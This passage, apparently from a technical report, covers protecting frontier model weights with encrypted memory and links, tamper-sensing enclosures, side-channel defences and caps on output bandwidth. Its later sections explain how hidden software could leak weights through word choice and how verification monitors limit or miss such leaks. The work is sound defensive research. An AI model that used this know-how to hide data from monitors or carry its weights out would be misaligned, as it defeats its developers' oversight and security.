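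Memory reads are less predictable in large models than in the networks in these tests. Many frontier models are mixtures of experts, so the weights they read vary from token to token. The chip can't check a tag that covers every expert in a layer if it reads only eight of them, so each expert would need its own tag. Encryption hides the contents of memory but not the addresses, so someone watching the wires could still see which experts the model used.

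The threat also differs, because an attacker can often reach an embedded computer's memory chips with a probe, while reaching HBM is much harder. Encryption in a data centre would therefore add more overhead to stop a rarer attack. However, it would reduce the area that needs defending. The draft SL5 standard requires tamper protection wherever readable weights exist, so if HBM held only encrypted data, only the processor die would need that protection.

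### Scrambling the layout instead

Jain and colleagues leave the weights unencrypted but hide how they are arranged in memory. Inference software normally stores a model's layers in order, in long continuous stretches of memory, so someone with a raw copy of the memory can work out which bytes belong where. Their software, CloakLM, loads the layers in random order and scatters each table of weights over randomly chosen 2-megabyte pages, which it can reshuffle later. The GPU's page tables record where everything is, so the model runs as usual. CloakLM also fills spare capacity on the bus between host and GPU with dummy traffic, to slow down anyone copying the memory over that bus.

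Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on Nvidia L40S cards, which use ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM, with models of 8, 14 and 30 billion weights. To simulate a thief, they copied the GPU's memory, grouped neighbouring pages, and tried different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but with it they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. The dummy traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

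CloakLM had no measurable effect on how fast the models answered. Each shuffle took 1.5 to 3 seconds, and the dummy traffic added 9 seconds to loading the smallest model and 35.5 seconds to loading the largest.

Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and the protection is much weaker than encryption. Sixty-four megabytes fill 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, too many to try one by one. But each page still contains about a million weights in their original sequence. A thief might match pages by their statistics, or compare them with a published model that the developer started from. No mathematical argument rules out such shortcuts, and a thief who has copied the memory can spend years looking for them.

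The page tables are another weakness. GPUs commonly keep them in their own memory, so a complete copy of that memory may include the tables needed to put the pages back in order. Jain and colleagues accept that an attacker who can read these tables defeats the scheme. They also trust the host, whereas a secure weight module is supposed to work without trusting it. CloakLM could make theft harder on GPUs that companies already own, but it can't replace encryption in a new device.

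### Links between accelerators

Replay is easier to stop on a link than in memory. The chips at both ends count the messages, and the receiver uses its own count to decrypt the next one. If an attacker records a message and sends it again, its count no longer matches the receiver's, so the tag check fails. Neither chip has to store a counter outside itself or maintain an integrity tree. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes this method for data entering and leaving Nvidia's GPUs.

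Nvidia's GPUs exchange data over links called NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that this traffic is unencrypted when eight Hopper GPUs work together in a protected group. Blackwell encrypts it for groups of up to eight. The software took longer than the hardware, and in August 2025 Nvidia still supported only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine. A user later reported running eight B200 GPUs with encrypted links in a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* According to another reply in the thread, Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at or near full speed.

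Rubin extends protection to a whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as one security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them, and VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus. Neither source specifies whether the encryption covers the wires to HBM.

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports a speed test of the Blackwell version, in which a Qwen model with 397 billion weights ran on a B300 server with confidential computing on and off. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 1% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. At one byte each, the weights took up about 397 gigabytes, and a B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so the model must have spanned at least two GPUs. Jain and colleagues cite older measurements that put the overhead of confidential computing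 at 10% to 20%.

The newer result falls within the 10% target that Gekker and colleagues suggested for a secure weight module, but it comes from Nvidia, which sells the hardware and had tuned the software for the purpose. Nvidia attributes the slowdown mainly to starting work on the GPU and moving data from the host, which suggests that link encryption itself causes little of it. The test did not measure how much encrypting HBM would slow the GPU.

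### When one model fills a rack

Mixture-of-experts models send the most data over the links, because the experts for one token may be on several GPUs. Suppose a model represents each token by 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, and every layer sends this vector to eight experts on other GPUs and gets eight vectors back. That is about 262 kilobytes per layer, or 16 megabytes per token in a model with 60 such layers. The finished token is a few bytes, so unless one enclosure surrounds the entire rack, the device has to encrypt millions of times more data between its chips than it exchanges with customers.

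This traffic also comes in bursts. According to Nvidia, GPUs sit idle when the links can't keep up. Encryption therefore has to run at the links' peak speed. Sender and receiver can prepare pads in advance, because both know the next count, but the receiver can't finish checking a tag until the whole message has arrived.

Encrypting the links between GPUs is harder when the switches that connect them also process the data. GPUs often need to add up partial results from many chips, and Nvidia's newest switches can do some of this addition as the data passes through, which can cut the traffic for such operations by up to half. A switch can't do ordinary addition on encrypted numbers, so it must have the keys to decrypt them. This makes every switch part of the trusted computing base and another place where readable data exists. Designers could encrypt data from GPU to GPU without giving the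 switches the keys, but they would lose the saving in traffic.

Busy links also need new keys from time to time, because the encryption counter runs out. Nvidia warned in 2025 that in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, an application would crash if the counter for transfers between processor and GPU ran out. That mode couldn't change keys while running, so the operator had to restart the virtual machine. A system that serves a model around the clock would need to change keys without stopping.

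The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires encrypted links to protect against altered data as well as eavesdropping. Because the requirement covers every link between accelerators in a Weight Enclave, Blackwell's eight-GPU limit would be a problem for a model that fills a rack. Rubin should remove that limit for models that fit in 72 GPUs, but larger jobs spread across several racks, which communicate over an ordinary data-centre network. Nvidia's newest network cards can encrypt that traffic at up to 200 gigabytes a second per GPU. But the card is separate from the GPU, so the data also needs protection between the two, or the card becomes one more component to trust.

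## Sealing a high-power accelerator against physical tampering

Even if a device encrypts its memory and links, the processor die must hold both the decryption keys and the unencrypted weights, so an attacker who can probe the die can bypass the encryption. Makers of HSMs have long dealt with this by wrapping the chip in an enclosure that detects a break-in and erases the keys. The textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* lists many protected chips, including those in bank cards, phones and vending machines. Nearly all of them use very little power, so they are easy to seal. An AI accelerator is harder to seal because it gives off about as much heat as a small electric heater.

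### How an HSM detects a break-in

In a typical high-end HSM, the manufacturer wraps the circuit board in a flexible sheet printed with a winding conductor, then sets the assembly in hard resin. A monitoring circuit constantly measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill cuts or displaces the conductor. The windings are too close together for a drill to pass between them easily, and they tend to tear if someone peels the resin away.

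Other sensors detect attacks that avoid the mesh. A brief dip in voltage can make a processor skip an instruction, such as a password check. A laser can flip a bit, and extreme cold makes memory hold its contents after the power goes off. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list sensors for voltage, lasers, radiation, temperature and the rate of temperature change. They suggest spreading the sensors around the device and letting each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't disable them all at a single point.

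The keys sit in a small static memory (SRAM) powered by a battery, which also keeps the sensors running when the device is unplugged. When a sensor detects an attack:

1. A simple circuit, which doesn't depend on the main processor's software, disconnects the key memory from its power supply.
2. The circuit connects the memory's supply line to ground, which drains the remaining charge.
3. The keys disappear, normally within a fraction of a second, and everything encrypted with them becomes unreadable.

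In 2002 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University tested a range of SRAM chips and found that some held data without power at temperatures above about −20 °C. Designers had long assumed that SRAM would do this only below that temperature, so they set their temperature alarms there.

The battery is a weak point, because the device erases itself if the battery dies in storage. One alternative is to derive the key from the enclosure. No two meshes have exactly the same electrical properties, so the device can measure its own mesh at start-up and calculate a key from the result. This is called a physically unclonable function (PUF). If someone drilled through the mesh while the power was off, the calculation gives the wrong key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same circuits can then switch to active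 monitoring while the device runs. The switch is necessary because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, deriving the key may take seconds, whereas some attacks require a response within milliseconds.

Radio waves could protect a larger space than a mesh can easily cover. A transmitter inside a metal case sends out a signal, and a receiver records how it bounces off the surfaces inside. Paul Staat and colleagues tried this in server cases in 2021. Under ideal conditions, they detected needles 0.1 millimetres thick pushed 16 millimetres into the case. Petrie and Aarne note that such tests have used only metal probes, and a plastic or glass probe would disturb the signal less.

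### What FIPS 140-3 requires

In outline, the four levels of physical security in FIPS 140-3 are:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque casing, with seals, coatings or locks that show evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong casing or hard resin, erasure of keys when someone opens a cover, and protection or testing against abnormal temperature and voltage |
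| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys at once, plus active protection against abnormal temperature, abnormal voltage and induced faults |

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the top rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. In the best-known such attack, in 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge extracted keys by exploiting a flaw in the device's commands, without having to penetrate the enclosure.

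A Level 4 certificate is weak evidence of security against a state, because NIST wrote the standard for sensitive but unclassified information. The US government uses separate equipment for classified secrets. Thiergart and colleagues point out that government bodies and their contractors can buy network encryptors certified by the National Security Agency (NSA) to a higher standard than FIPS 140-3 Level 3. Ordinary AI companies can't buy these. A commercial laboratory also certifies a device by checking it against published requirements, and it has a far smaller budget than an OC5 operation, which can spend years on one target. The standard has a section on attacks that measure power use or radio emissions, but certificates commonly mark it "not applicable".

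Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate. Manufacturers keep their designs secret, and Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of more advanced defences in private US government projects. Attack tools are getting cheaper. O'Gara and colleagues give two examples: scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can cut or add wires on a finished chip. Chip factories need similar tools to investigate faults, so these tools are unlikely to become scarce. However, smaller features and extra layers of metal make it harder to find the right wire.

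### Erasing a terabyte

Overwriting a terabyte of weights on a solid-state drive at 5 gigabytes a second would take 200 seconds, which gives an intruder plenty of time to cut the power. Destroying the key to encrypted weights is much faster, but it works only if the module encrypted every stored copy, including temporary files and error dumps, and the intruder can't get the key elsewhere.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much faster to overwrite because it is built to move data quickly. A Blackwell GPU with 192 gigabytes of HBM running at 8 terabytes a second could in principle overwrite all of it in 24 milliseconds. At 1,200 watts that takes 29 joules, which capacitors inside the enclosure could supply if the attacker cut the power. But the GPU would have to be working properly at the time. It is safer to encrypt HBM as well, so that destroying one key on the die makes all of it unreadable.

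In either case, some readable data remains on the die, including the block of weights in use, intermediate results from customers' requests, and the memory key until the device erases it. The caches and registers of a large GPU hold roughly 100 megabytes, about 0.01% of a terabyte of weights, so the key is far more valuable to an attacker than the fragment of the model stored beside it.

Unless memory is deliberately wiped, it keeps its contents for a short time after losing power. In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Alex Halderman and colleagues cut the power to ordinary computer memory and found that at normal operating temperatures the contents disappeared completely within 2.5 to 35 seconds, depending on the machine. When they chilled the memory to about −50 °C with an upturned can of compressed air, fewer than 1% of the bits had changed after ten minutes without power. HBM uses the same basic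 type of memory cell and runs hot, so it should lose its contents quickly, but no comparable measurements of HBM appear to be public.

An attacker can't unplug HBM and move it to another machine, as Halderman's team did with ordinary memory modules. They might instead restart the accelerator with malicious firmware and read what is left in memory. Secure start-up code should prevent this, particularly if it clears the memory before doing anything else. If the accelerator is liquid-cooled, someone who controls the coolant supply might also be able to chill the chip without opening the enclosure, so the module should measure the incoming coolant's temperature and treat a sudden drop as an attack.

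### Getting 1,200 watts through a sealed wall

HSM cards draw tens of watts, and a card powered only by its slot can draw at most 75 watts. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, according to Petrie and Aarne. At that rate, the 72 GPUs in one rack would produce about 86 kilowatts, and the whole rack would produce around 120 kilowatts.

Resin shows why the usual method doesn't scale. The temperature difference across a slab is

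Δ*T* = *Pd* / *kA*,

where *P* is the heat passing through, *d* the thickness, *k* the material's thermal conductivity and *A* the area. Suppose the heat escapes through 5 millimetres of good heat-conducting resin (*k* = 1 watt per metre per degree) over an area of 10 by 10 centimetres. A 25-watt HSM would then run 12.5 °C hotter than the outside of the casing. A 1,200-watt accelerator would have to run 600 °C hotter, and it would fail long before that.

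Designers therefore have to choose whether to put the cooling plate inside or outside the seal. If the plate is outside, the mesh has to fit between the plate and the chip, where Petrie and Aarne say it must be very thin and conduct heat very well. With 1,200 watts passing through 16 square centimetres, an ordinary plastic film 0.1 millimetres thick would add about 375 °C to the chip's temperature. A ceramic or silicon layer of the same thickness could add less than 1 °C, but somebody would have to develop one with built-in sensing lines.

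If the cooling plate goes inside the enclosure, coolant has to cross the seal. Removing 1,200 watts with water that warms by 10 °C takes 1.7 litres a minute, and a 120-kilowatt rack needs about 170 litres a minute. An attacker might push a probe through any pipe opening. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with a porous barrier, or keeping a closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure that passes its heat to an outside loop through a solid wall. A closed loop avoids the openings, but nobody can reach its pump if it fails. For air cooling, they propose a metal foam that blocks any straight path inside, with radio sensing to detect changes in the foam's shape.

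Power is easier to bring through the seal at a higher voltage because the current is lower. A GPU's circuits run at about 0.8 volts, so 1,200 watts means 1,500 amps, which a chip package takes in through many contacts. If the seal also encloses the voltage regulators, the same power can enter at 48 volts and 25 amps through a few thick conductors. Optical cables are thin and carry only encrypted data, but each one needs a gap in the mesh.

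### Chip, board, server or rack

The choice of boundary affects repairs as well as heat, because accelerators fail often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that during 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times and faults in their HBM another 72 times. That is about 9 faults a year for every 100 GPUs. The table applies that rate, and 1,200 watts per GPU, to four possible enclosures.

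| What the seal encloses | GPUs | Heat from GPUs | GPU faults per year | Connections inside the seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 1 | 1.2 kW | 0.09 | Processor to HBM |
| Board with two GPUs | 2 | 2.4 kW | 0.2 | Between the two GPUs |
| Server | 8 | 9.6 kW | 0.7 | Among eight GPUs |
| Rack | 72 | 86 kW | 6.5 | Among all 72 GPUs |

Sealing the package itself leaves the least to defend. Petrie and Aarne expect that tampering with logic inside a chip-scale enclosure would take advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam, and they would add a larger outer enclosure to keep such equipment away from the chip. The manufacturer could also seal the package early, before many people have handled the chip. But the chip maker has to cooperate, the seal has to withstand the most concentrated heat, and every connection leaving the package needs encryption.

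A sealed rack is easier to build because the enclosure can fit around standard equipment. Traffic between the 72 GPUs stays inside, so a developer might not need to encrypt it. But the enclosure has a larger surface to defend, and an attacker who gets through it once reaches every GPU.

Failures are a harder problem. If the rack stayed shut for four years and every fault permanently disabled a GPU, it would lose about 22 of its 72 GPUs. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since a restart clears some faults. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spare accelerators, as solid-state drives include spare memory. They note that this suits Nvidia's rack, where central switches connect the GPUs, better than the grid layout of Google's TPUs. In a grid, one failed chip interrupts the route between others.

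Sealing the whole server or board looks like the better compromise for a first product. This enclosure is large enough to contain the voltage regulators and cooling plates, yet an operator can afford to replace the whole unit when one part fails. Parts that never handle readable weights, such as main power supplies and pumps, can stay outside where technicians can reach them. At the other extreme, the enclosure could be the entire building, as in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026).

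### False alarms and repairs

An enclosure sensitive enough to detect a thin needle may also raise a false alarm when a pump vibrates. O'Gara and colleagues warn that alarms that are rare for one chip could disrupt a cluster of thousands. If each of 16,384 sealed GPUs had one false alarm every ten years, the cluster would have four or five a day. For comparison, Meta's training run had about eight unexpected interruptions a day from all causes.

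The damage from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. If the module only erases its keys, the owner can check it, reload the weights and use it again. If it destroys its own chip, the owner loses an expensive accelerator. Protecting weights requires only erasing the keys. But the owner also has to know that the alarm went off, because an attacker might have altered the device and could wait for new weights to arrive. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send a message that all is well, so that staff can investigate any that stop sending it.

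Similarly, nobody should open a unit for repair while it still holds keys. FIPS 140-3 takes this approach, requiring a device to erase its unprotected keys when maintenance starts and again when it ends. A badly damaged unit may be unable to confirm that it has erased anything. Its owner should then destroy the parts that could contain keys, although this means the manufacturer cannot find out why those parts failed.

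Resealing the unit is harder than opening it, because a technician could leave a probe inside, fit a new mesh around it and register the result as a genuine enclosure. The model's owner therefore has to trust whoever reseals it. That could be the factory, which would mean shipping failed units back, or two people from different organisations working together on site. Operators who now replace a faulty part within hours might have to stock complete sealed units instead.

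### Measuring a chip from outside

An attacker may be able to learn about the weights without triggering any sensor. A chip's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes. An attacker who knows the inputs can use these variations to test guesses about a weight.

Suppose the chip uses more power when the result of a multiplication contains more binary ones. The attacker feeds in 3, 4 and 5. If the weight is 5, the products are 15, 20 and 25, which in binary contain four, two and three ones. If the weight is 7, the products are 21, 28 and 35, which each contain three ones. Power readings that go high, low, middle therefore fit a weight of 5 and rule out 7. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker averages over many inputs and picks the best match from the 256 possible values of an 8-bit weight.

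Researchers have carried out such attacks on several small devices:

- Lejla Batina and colleagues, in *CSI NN* (2019), held an electromagnetic probe near a simple microcontroller of the kind found in wearables. They recovered the weights of small neural networks, along with the number of layers and neurons. Two of the four researchers later helped to write the report by O'Gara and colleagues.
- Anuj Dubey and colleagues, in *MaskedNet* (2020), attacked a small network on a reprogrammable chip. They needed only 200 power measurements to extract weights.
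- Péter Horváth and colleagues, in *BarraCUDA* (2023), recovered the weights of an image-recognition network from the electromagnetic emissions of an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer with a GPU.
- Henrique Teles Maia and colleagues, in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?* (2022), placed a $3 magnetic sensor near the power cable of a desktop GPU. They worked out a network's structure from a single run, but not its weights.

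None of these attacks recovered weights from a data-centre accelerator, where a huge number of multipliers run at once and obscure one another's signals. In a simple model that treats the other multipliers as random noise, the number of measurements needed grows in proportion to how many are running. With 100,000 times as many multipliers, Dubey's attack would need 20 million measurements instead of 200. But if every token gave one measurement and the model produced 100 tokens a second, an attacker could record them all in a little over two days. At 10 gigabytes a second, the recording would fill two petabytes, which a state could easily store.

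The true number could be far higher. The attacker chooses only tokens, which the model converts into vectors using secret weights, so the attacker doesn't initially know the inputs to the multipliers. An accelerator also processes many customers' requests together. Nobody has shown that the attack works at this scale or, it seems, that it fails.

The encryption keys may be an easier target. Cryptographers have used power measurements to recover encryption keys from unprotected chips since the late 1990s, and a module with encrypted memory would use its key billions of times a second. An attacker who recovered the memory key and could also tap the memory would have the whole model, so the encryption engines are the first thing to protect.

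A common defence is masking, in which the chip splits each secret value at random into two parts and computes on them separately, so that neither part alone reveals anything. When Dubey and colleagues masked their neural network, it took 2.8 times as long to run and 2.3 times the chip area. Few developers would accept that for a whole accelerator. Masking only the AES engines is more practical, because they would occupy only about 4% of the chip even at Rubin's memory speed, and tripling their area would bring that to about 12%. The module could also change its keys often, so that an attacker collects too few measurements of any one key. Encrypting the computation itself wouldn't necessarily remove the leak. Ganji (2025), in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, warned that an attacker taking measurements of the chip might still extract weights, although suitable cryptographic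 methods can stop some physical attacks with considerable overhead.

For the weights, shielding is more practical than masking. A metal enclosure weakens radio emissions, and voltage regulators and capacitors inside it smooth out the fastest changes in power use. Thiergart and colleagues require racks shielded to an NSA specification, in shielded rooms, with power conditioning to prevent power-line analysis. They haven't settled whether the racks need to meet the full specification or a weaker version would do. A module outside such a room would need more of this protection built in.

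### Enclosures designed for other purposes

Much of the recent thinking about sealed AI chips comes from people who want to verify how developers use them. Petrie and Aarne wrote their report for ARIA, a British government research agency, as part of a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. FlexHEG adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an accelerator. The processor checks that the work follows agreed rules, such as a limit on the computation used in training, and the enclosure stops the chip's owner from tampering with the accelerator or the processor. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues for a similar combination.

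Enclosures for verification and for protecting weights could share a mesh, sensors and cooling system, but they serve different purposes. Petrie and Aarne say a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, because an inspector who finds a broken seal knows that somebody has cheated. Tamper evidence does little to protect weights, since a thief keeps the copy even if the owner later discovers the theft. A secure weight module therefore has to respond before the attacker reaches anything readable.

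For agreements about future use, flexHEG needs a harsher response to tampering than a weight module does, because erasing data isn't enough if the owner could keep using the chip without the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne discuss ways to destroy the chip, including a burst of high voltage from capacitors and a thin layer of nanothermite, a reactive material that generates intense heat when ignited. They would like the whole system to add no more than 1% or 2% to costs in typical conditions, or perhaps 20% with high-level support.

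*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a post on a forecasting blog, names two companies already working on enclosures, Tamper Sec and Earendil, but leaves open how their products compare with the protection that researchers have in mind. O'Gara and colleagues write that nobody has tested existing anti-tamper methods extensively on high-performance AI chips, and that most hardware security research concerns low-power devices such as smart cards. They call protection "tamper-proof" only if no relevant attacker has the means to defeat it. By that definition, no enclosure on sale is known to be tamper-proof against a state.

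### Where the 18-month estimate comes from

Gekker and colleagues estimate that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop. They attribute this estimate to "leading firms", but the source they cite is a five-page chapter on HSMs from a 2023 book. The chapter covers what HSMs do, how the market is growing and what Swiss companies should consider when using them, but gives no development time for any kind of tamper resistance.

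The same range appears in research on verifying international AI agreements, where it applies to mechanisms such as on-chip metering of computation and excludes a further four years for deployment. It may come from a forecast by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, CNAS considered three threat models, each requiring hardware that is harder to develop than the last. The easiest needs only firmware updates, which would take months but give weak guarantees. The blog's author would take about a year off the timelines for the ideal versions, but is "quite uncertain" about the adjustment.

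If CNAS is the origin, the estimate came from a think tank rather than from firms that build enclosures, and it concerned governance mechanisms in general. Either way, the published citation doesn't support it, so it is best treated as an informed guess. It also gives little indication of when protected chips would be in wide use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. An enclosure that fits around existing accelerators could arrive sooner, which is a strong reason to start with the board or server instead of the chip.

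## Limiting what the model's outputs reveal

Even a sealed enclosure must output answers, and every answer depends on the weights. Compromised software inside the enclosure can hide exact weights in ordinary-looking text. Customers can calculate some of the weights if they receive detailed outputs, such as the probability of each possible next token. Even if they receive only text, they can use it to train another model to imitate the original, a process called distillation.

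### How long a hidden copy takes to leave

Suppose a model finds "big" and "large" almost equally likely as the next word. Software under a thief's control could pick "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, and an accomplice with an ordinary account could collect the bits from the answers. Hiding a message inside an innocent one is called steganography. A chip whose circuits can only run the model could not run the thief's software, but a GPU in a sealed box could.

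However clever the code, the thief can't send more bits than the device lets out. If the model has *M* bits and at most *B* bits can leave per second, the minimum time for a theft is

*T* = *M* / *B*.

A 2-terabyte model has 16 trillion bits. If the device can send 1 megabit per second, *T*, the minimum time to send out all the weights, is 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. A large commercial service needs a much higher limit. A token from a vocabulary of 65,536 takes 16 bits, so a service that sends a million tokens a second needs 16 megabits per second, which reduces *T* to a million seconds, or just under 12 days.

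The limit has to apply to the combined output of all the devices that hold the model. If a hundred modules can each send 1 megabit per second, a thief who controls all of them can take a different hundredth of the weights from each and have the full set in under two days.

Compression shortens these times. Companies already compress weights to run models cheaply, but they need a form that the chip can use quickly. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Their method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the nearest entry in a short list of typical patterns, then does the same with the errors that remain.

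Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per weight and retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by only 1.6%. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. A model already stored at 8 bits per weight would shrink 7-fold. With 16-fold compression, the 185-day theft would take 12 days and the 12-day theft would take 17 hours.

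The abstract also gives a figure of 100-fold, but the evidence for it is weaker. This figure is based on how closely the compressed weights of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, matched the originals, rather than on a test of a repaired copy. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 48.5% on MMLU after being compressed to 1.52 bits per weight and retrained on much less data, whereas its developers reported about 70% for the original.

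A faster theft also gives the defender less time to notice it. If the defender has a 1% chance of detecting the thief each day, a 185-day theft has a 16% chance of success and a 12-day theft has an 89% chance. Brown and colleagues tested several defences, including making weights harder to compress. They preferred forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks in the weights that identify a stolen copy. Watermarks require few resources, but they help only after the theft.

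Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. This is usually reasonable, because a transformer with missing layers doesn't work. But a thief who already has an earlier version needs only the changes. If the developer fine-tuned a 2-terabyte model with adapters 1% of its size, the thief could send those 20 gigabytes out through a cap of 1 megabit per second in less than two days.

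### Sending less out

In a February 2024 post for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt argued that a developer might be able to serve customers while sending out less data than the weights contain. Under Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb for efficient training, a model has about one weight for every 20 training tokens. A company that expected its best model to generate vastly more tokens than it had trained on would do better to spend more on training. Greenblatt concluded that the model's lifetime output probably wouldn't exceed its size by more than a few orders of magnitude.

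Greenblatt proposed closing the remaining gap with a second, weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. A copy runs on each side of the boundary and predicts the strong model's next token. The device then uses arithmetic coding to send only the information that the weak model failed to predict. A token to which the weak model gave a probability of *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a token given 90% takes about 0.15 bits and one given 0.1% takes about 10. Greenblatt thought an average of 0.1 bits per token was plausible, but called himself "radically uncertain".

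The scheme depends heavily on that average. A service sending a million tokens a second generates about 32 trillion a year. At 16 bits each, that is 63 terabytes, or 32 times the size of a 2-terabyte model. At 0.1 bits each, it is about 0.4 terabytes, a fifth of the model. But a thief can also compress the model, and a 16-fold compressed copy is only 0.125 terabytes. Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

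In the LessWrong discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, one commenter calculated that hiding 128 bytes in every user session would leak a 0.64-terabyte model in 550 months at 10 million sessions a month, but in only 5.5 months at a billion. The person who replied acknowledged that upload limits need total output to be similar in size to the weights.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues makes the same assumption and says that organisations need other controls if it is false. The standard caps the data leaving a Weight Enclave but doesn't give a number, because the right limit depends on the model's size and the expected attackers. Labs could stay under the cap by removing a model's reasoning from its answers, or by combining results before sending them out. A strong model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, and weaker models outside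 the enclave could run it.

To protect a 2-terabyte model for two years against a thief who can compress the weights 16-fold, the output cap would have to be about 16 kilobits per second, or 1,000 tokens a second at 16 bits each. That might be enough for an internal research team, but it is too little for a public service.

The format of the answers also affects how many tokens fit under a bandwidth cap. Chatbots often stream each token separately, wrapped in about 200 bytes of packaging, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026). A cap of 1 megabit per second would let through only 625 such tokens per second, compared with 62,500 at 16 bits each. A sensible design would send bare tokens across the boundary and add the packaging outside.

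### Checking answers against a second run

A developer can also take away most of the thief's freedom to choose words. A model picks tokens partly at random, but its random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the developer fixes the seed, there is normally only one correct token at each position. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use this to check a server's answers:

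1. A gateway records each prompt, answer and seed.
2. An isolated server with its own copy of the model selects some of these records at random, so the thief can't tell which answers it will check.
3. The isolated server runs the model once over the prompt and answer together. This gives the probabilities at every position at once, which is several times faster than generating the answer again.
4. It applies the seed, works out which token the model should have chosen at each position, and looks for differences.

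Honest servers' outputs sometimes differ too. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. GPUs change the order depending on how busy they are, and when two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens could come out differently. The check has to accept any token that rounding could explain, and a thief can hide data in the choice between acceptable tokens. A position with *k* acceptable tokens can carry at most log₂ *k* bits.

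On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the check left thieves with less than 0.5% of the data capacity of unchecked text. Cankaya and colleagues convert this to about 0.1 bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that the check would increase the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte model from one day to more than 200. Cankaya and colleagues use the same leak rate but estimate under three days. The estimates differ because Rinberg and colleagues assume about a terabyte of traffic a day, while Cankaya and colleagues assume 200,000 GPUs each generating 2,000 tokens a second, roughly 70 times as much traffic.

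The table applies these rates and RAND's limit for an isolated network to a 2-terabyte model. "Checked" means a leak of 0.1 bits per token.

| What can leave | Bits per second for the thief | Whole model | After 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 gigabytes a month | 150,000 | 40 months | 2.5 months |
| 1 megabit per second | 1 million | 185 days | 12 days |
| 1 million tokens a second, unchecked | 16 million | 12 days | 17 hours |
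| 1 million tokens a second, checked | 100,000 | 5 years | 116 days |
| 400 million tokens a second, checked | 40 million | 4.6 days | 7 hours |

Rinberg and colleagues prove limits on the leak, but the proofs assume an honest checking server, logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and no side channels. One proof limits the leak to about 0.02 bits per token if the accomplice can't learn the seed and at most 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens. They warn that an attacker might find prompts that produce more such positions.

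A patient thief might also stay below any alarm threshold set for a single token. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore add up evidence over many answers. Their monitor counts differences most heavily at positions where the correct token scored far above the alternatives, because rounding rarely causes those differences. If ordinary traffic continues to resemble the calibration traffic, the chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%.

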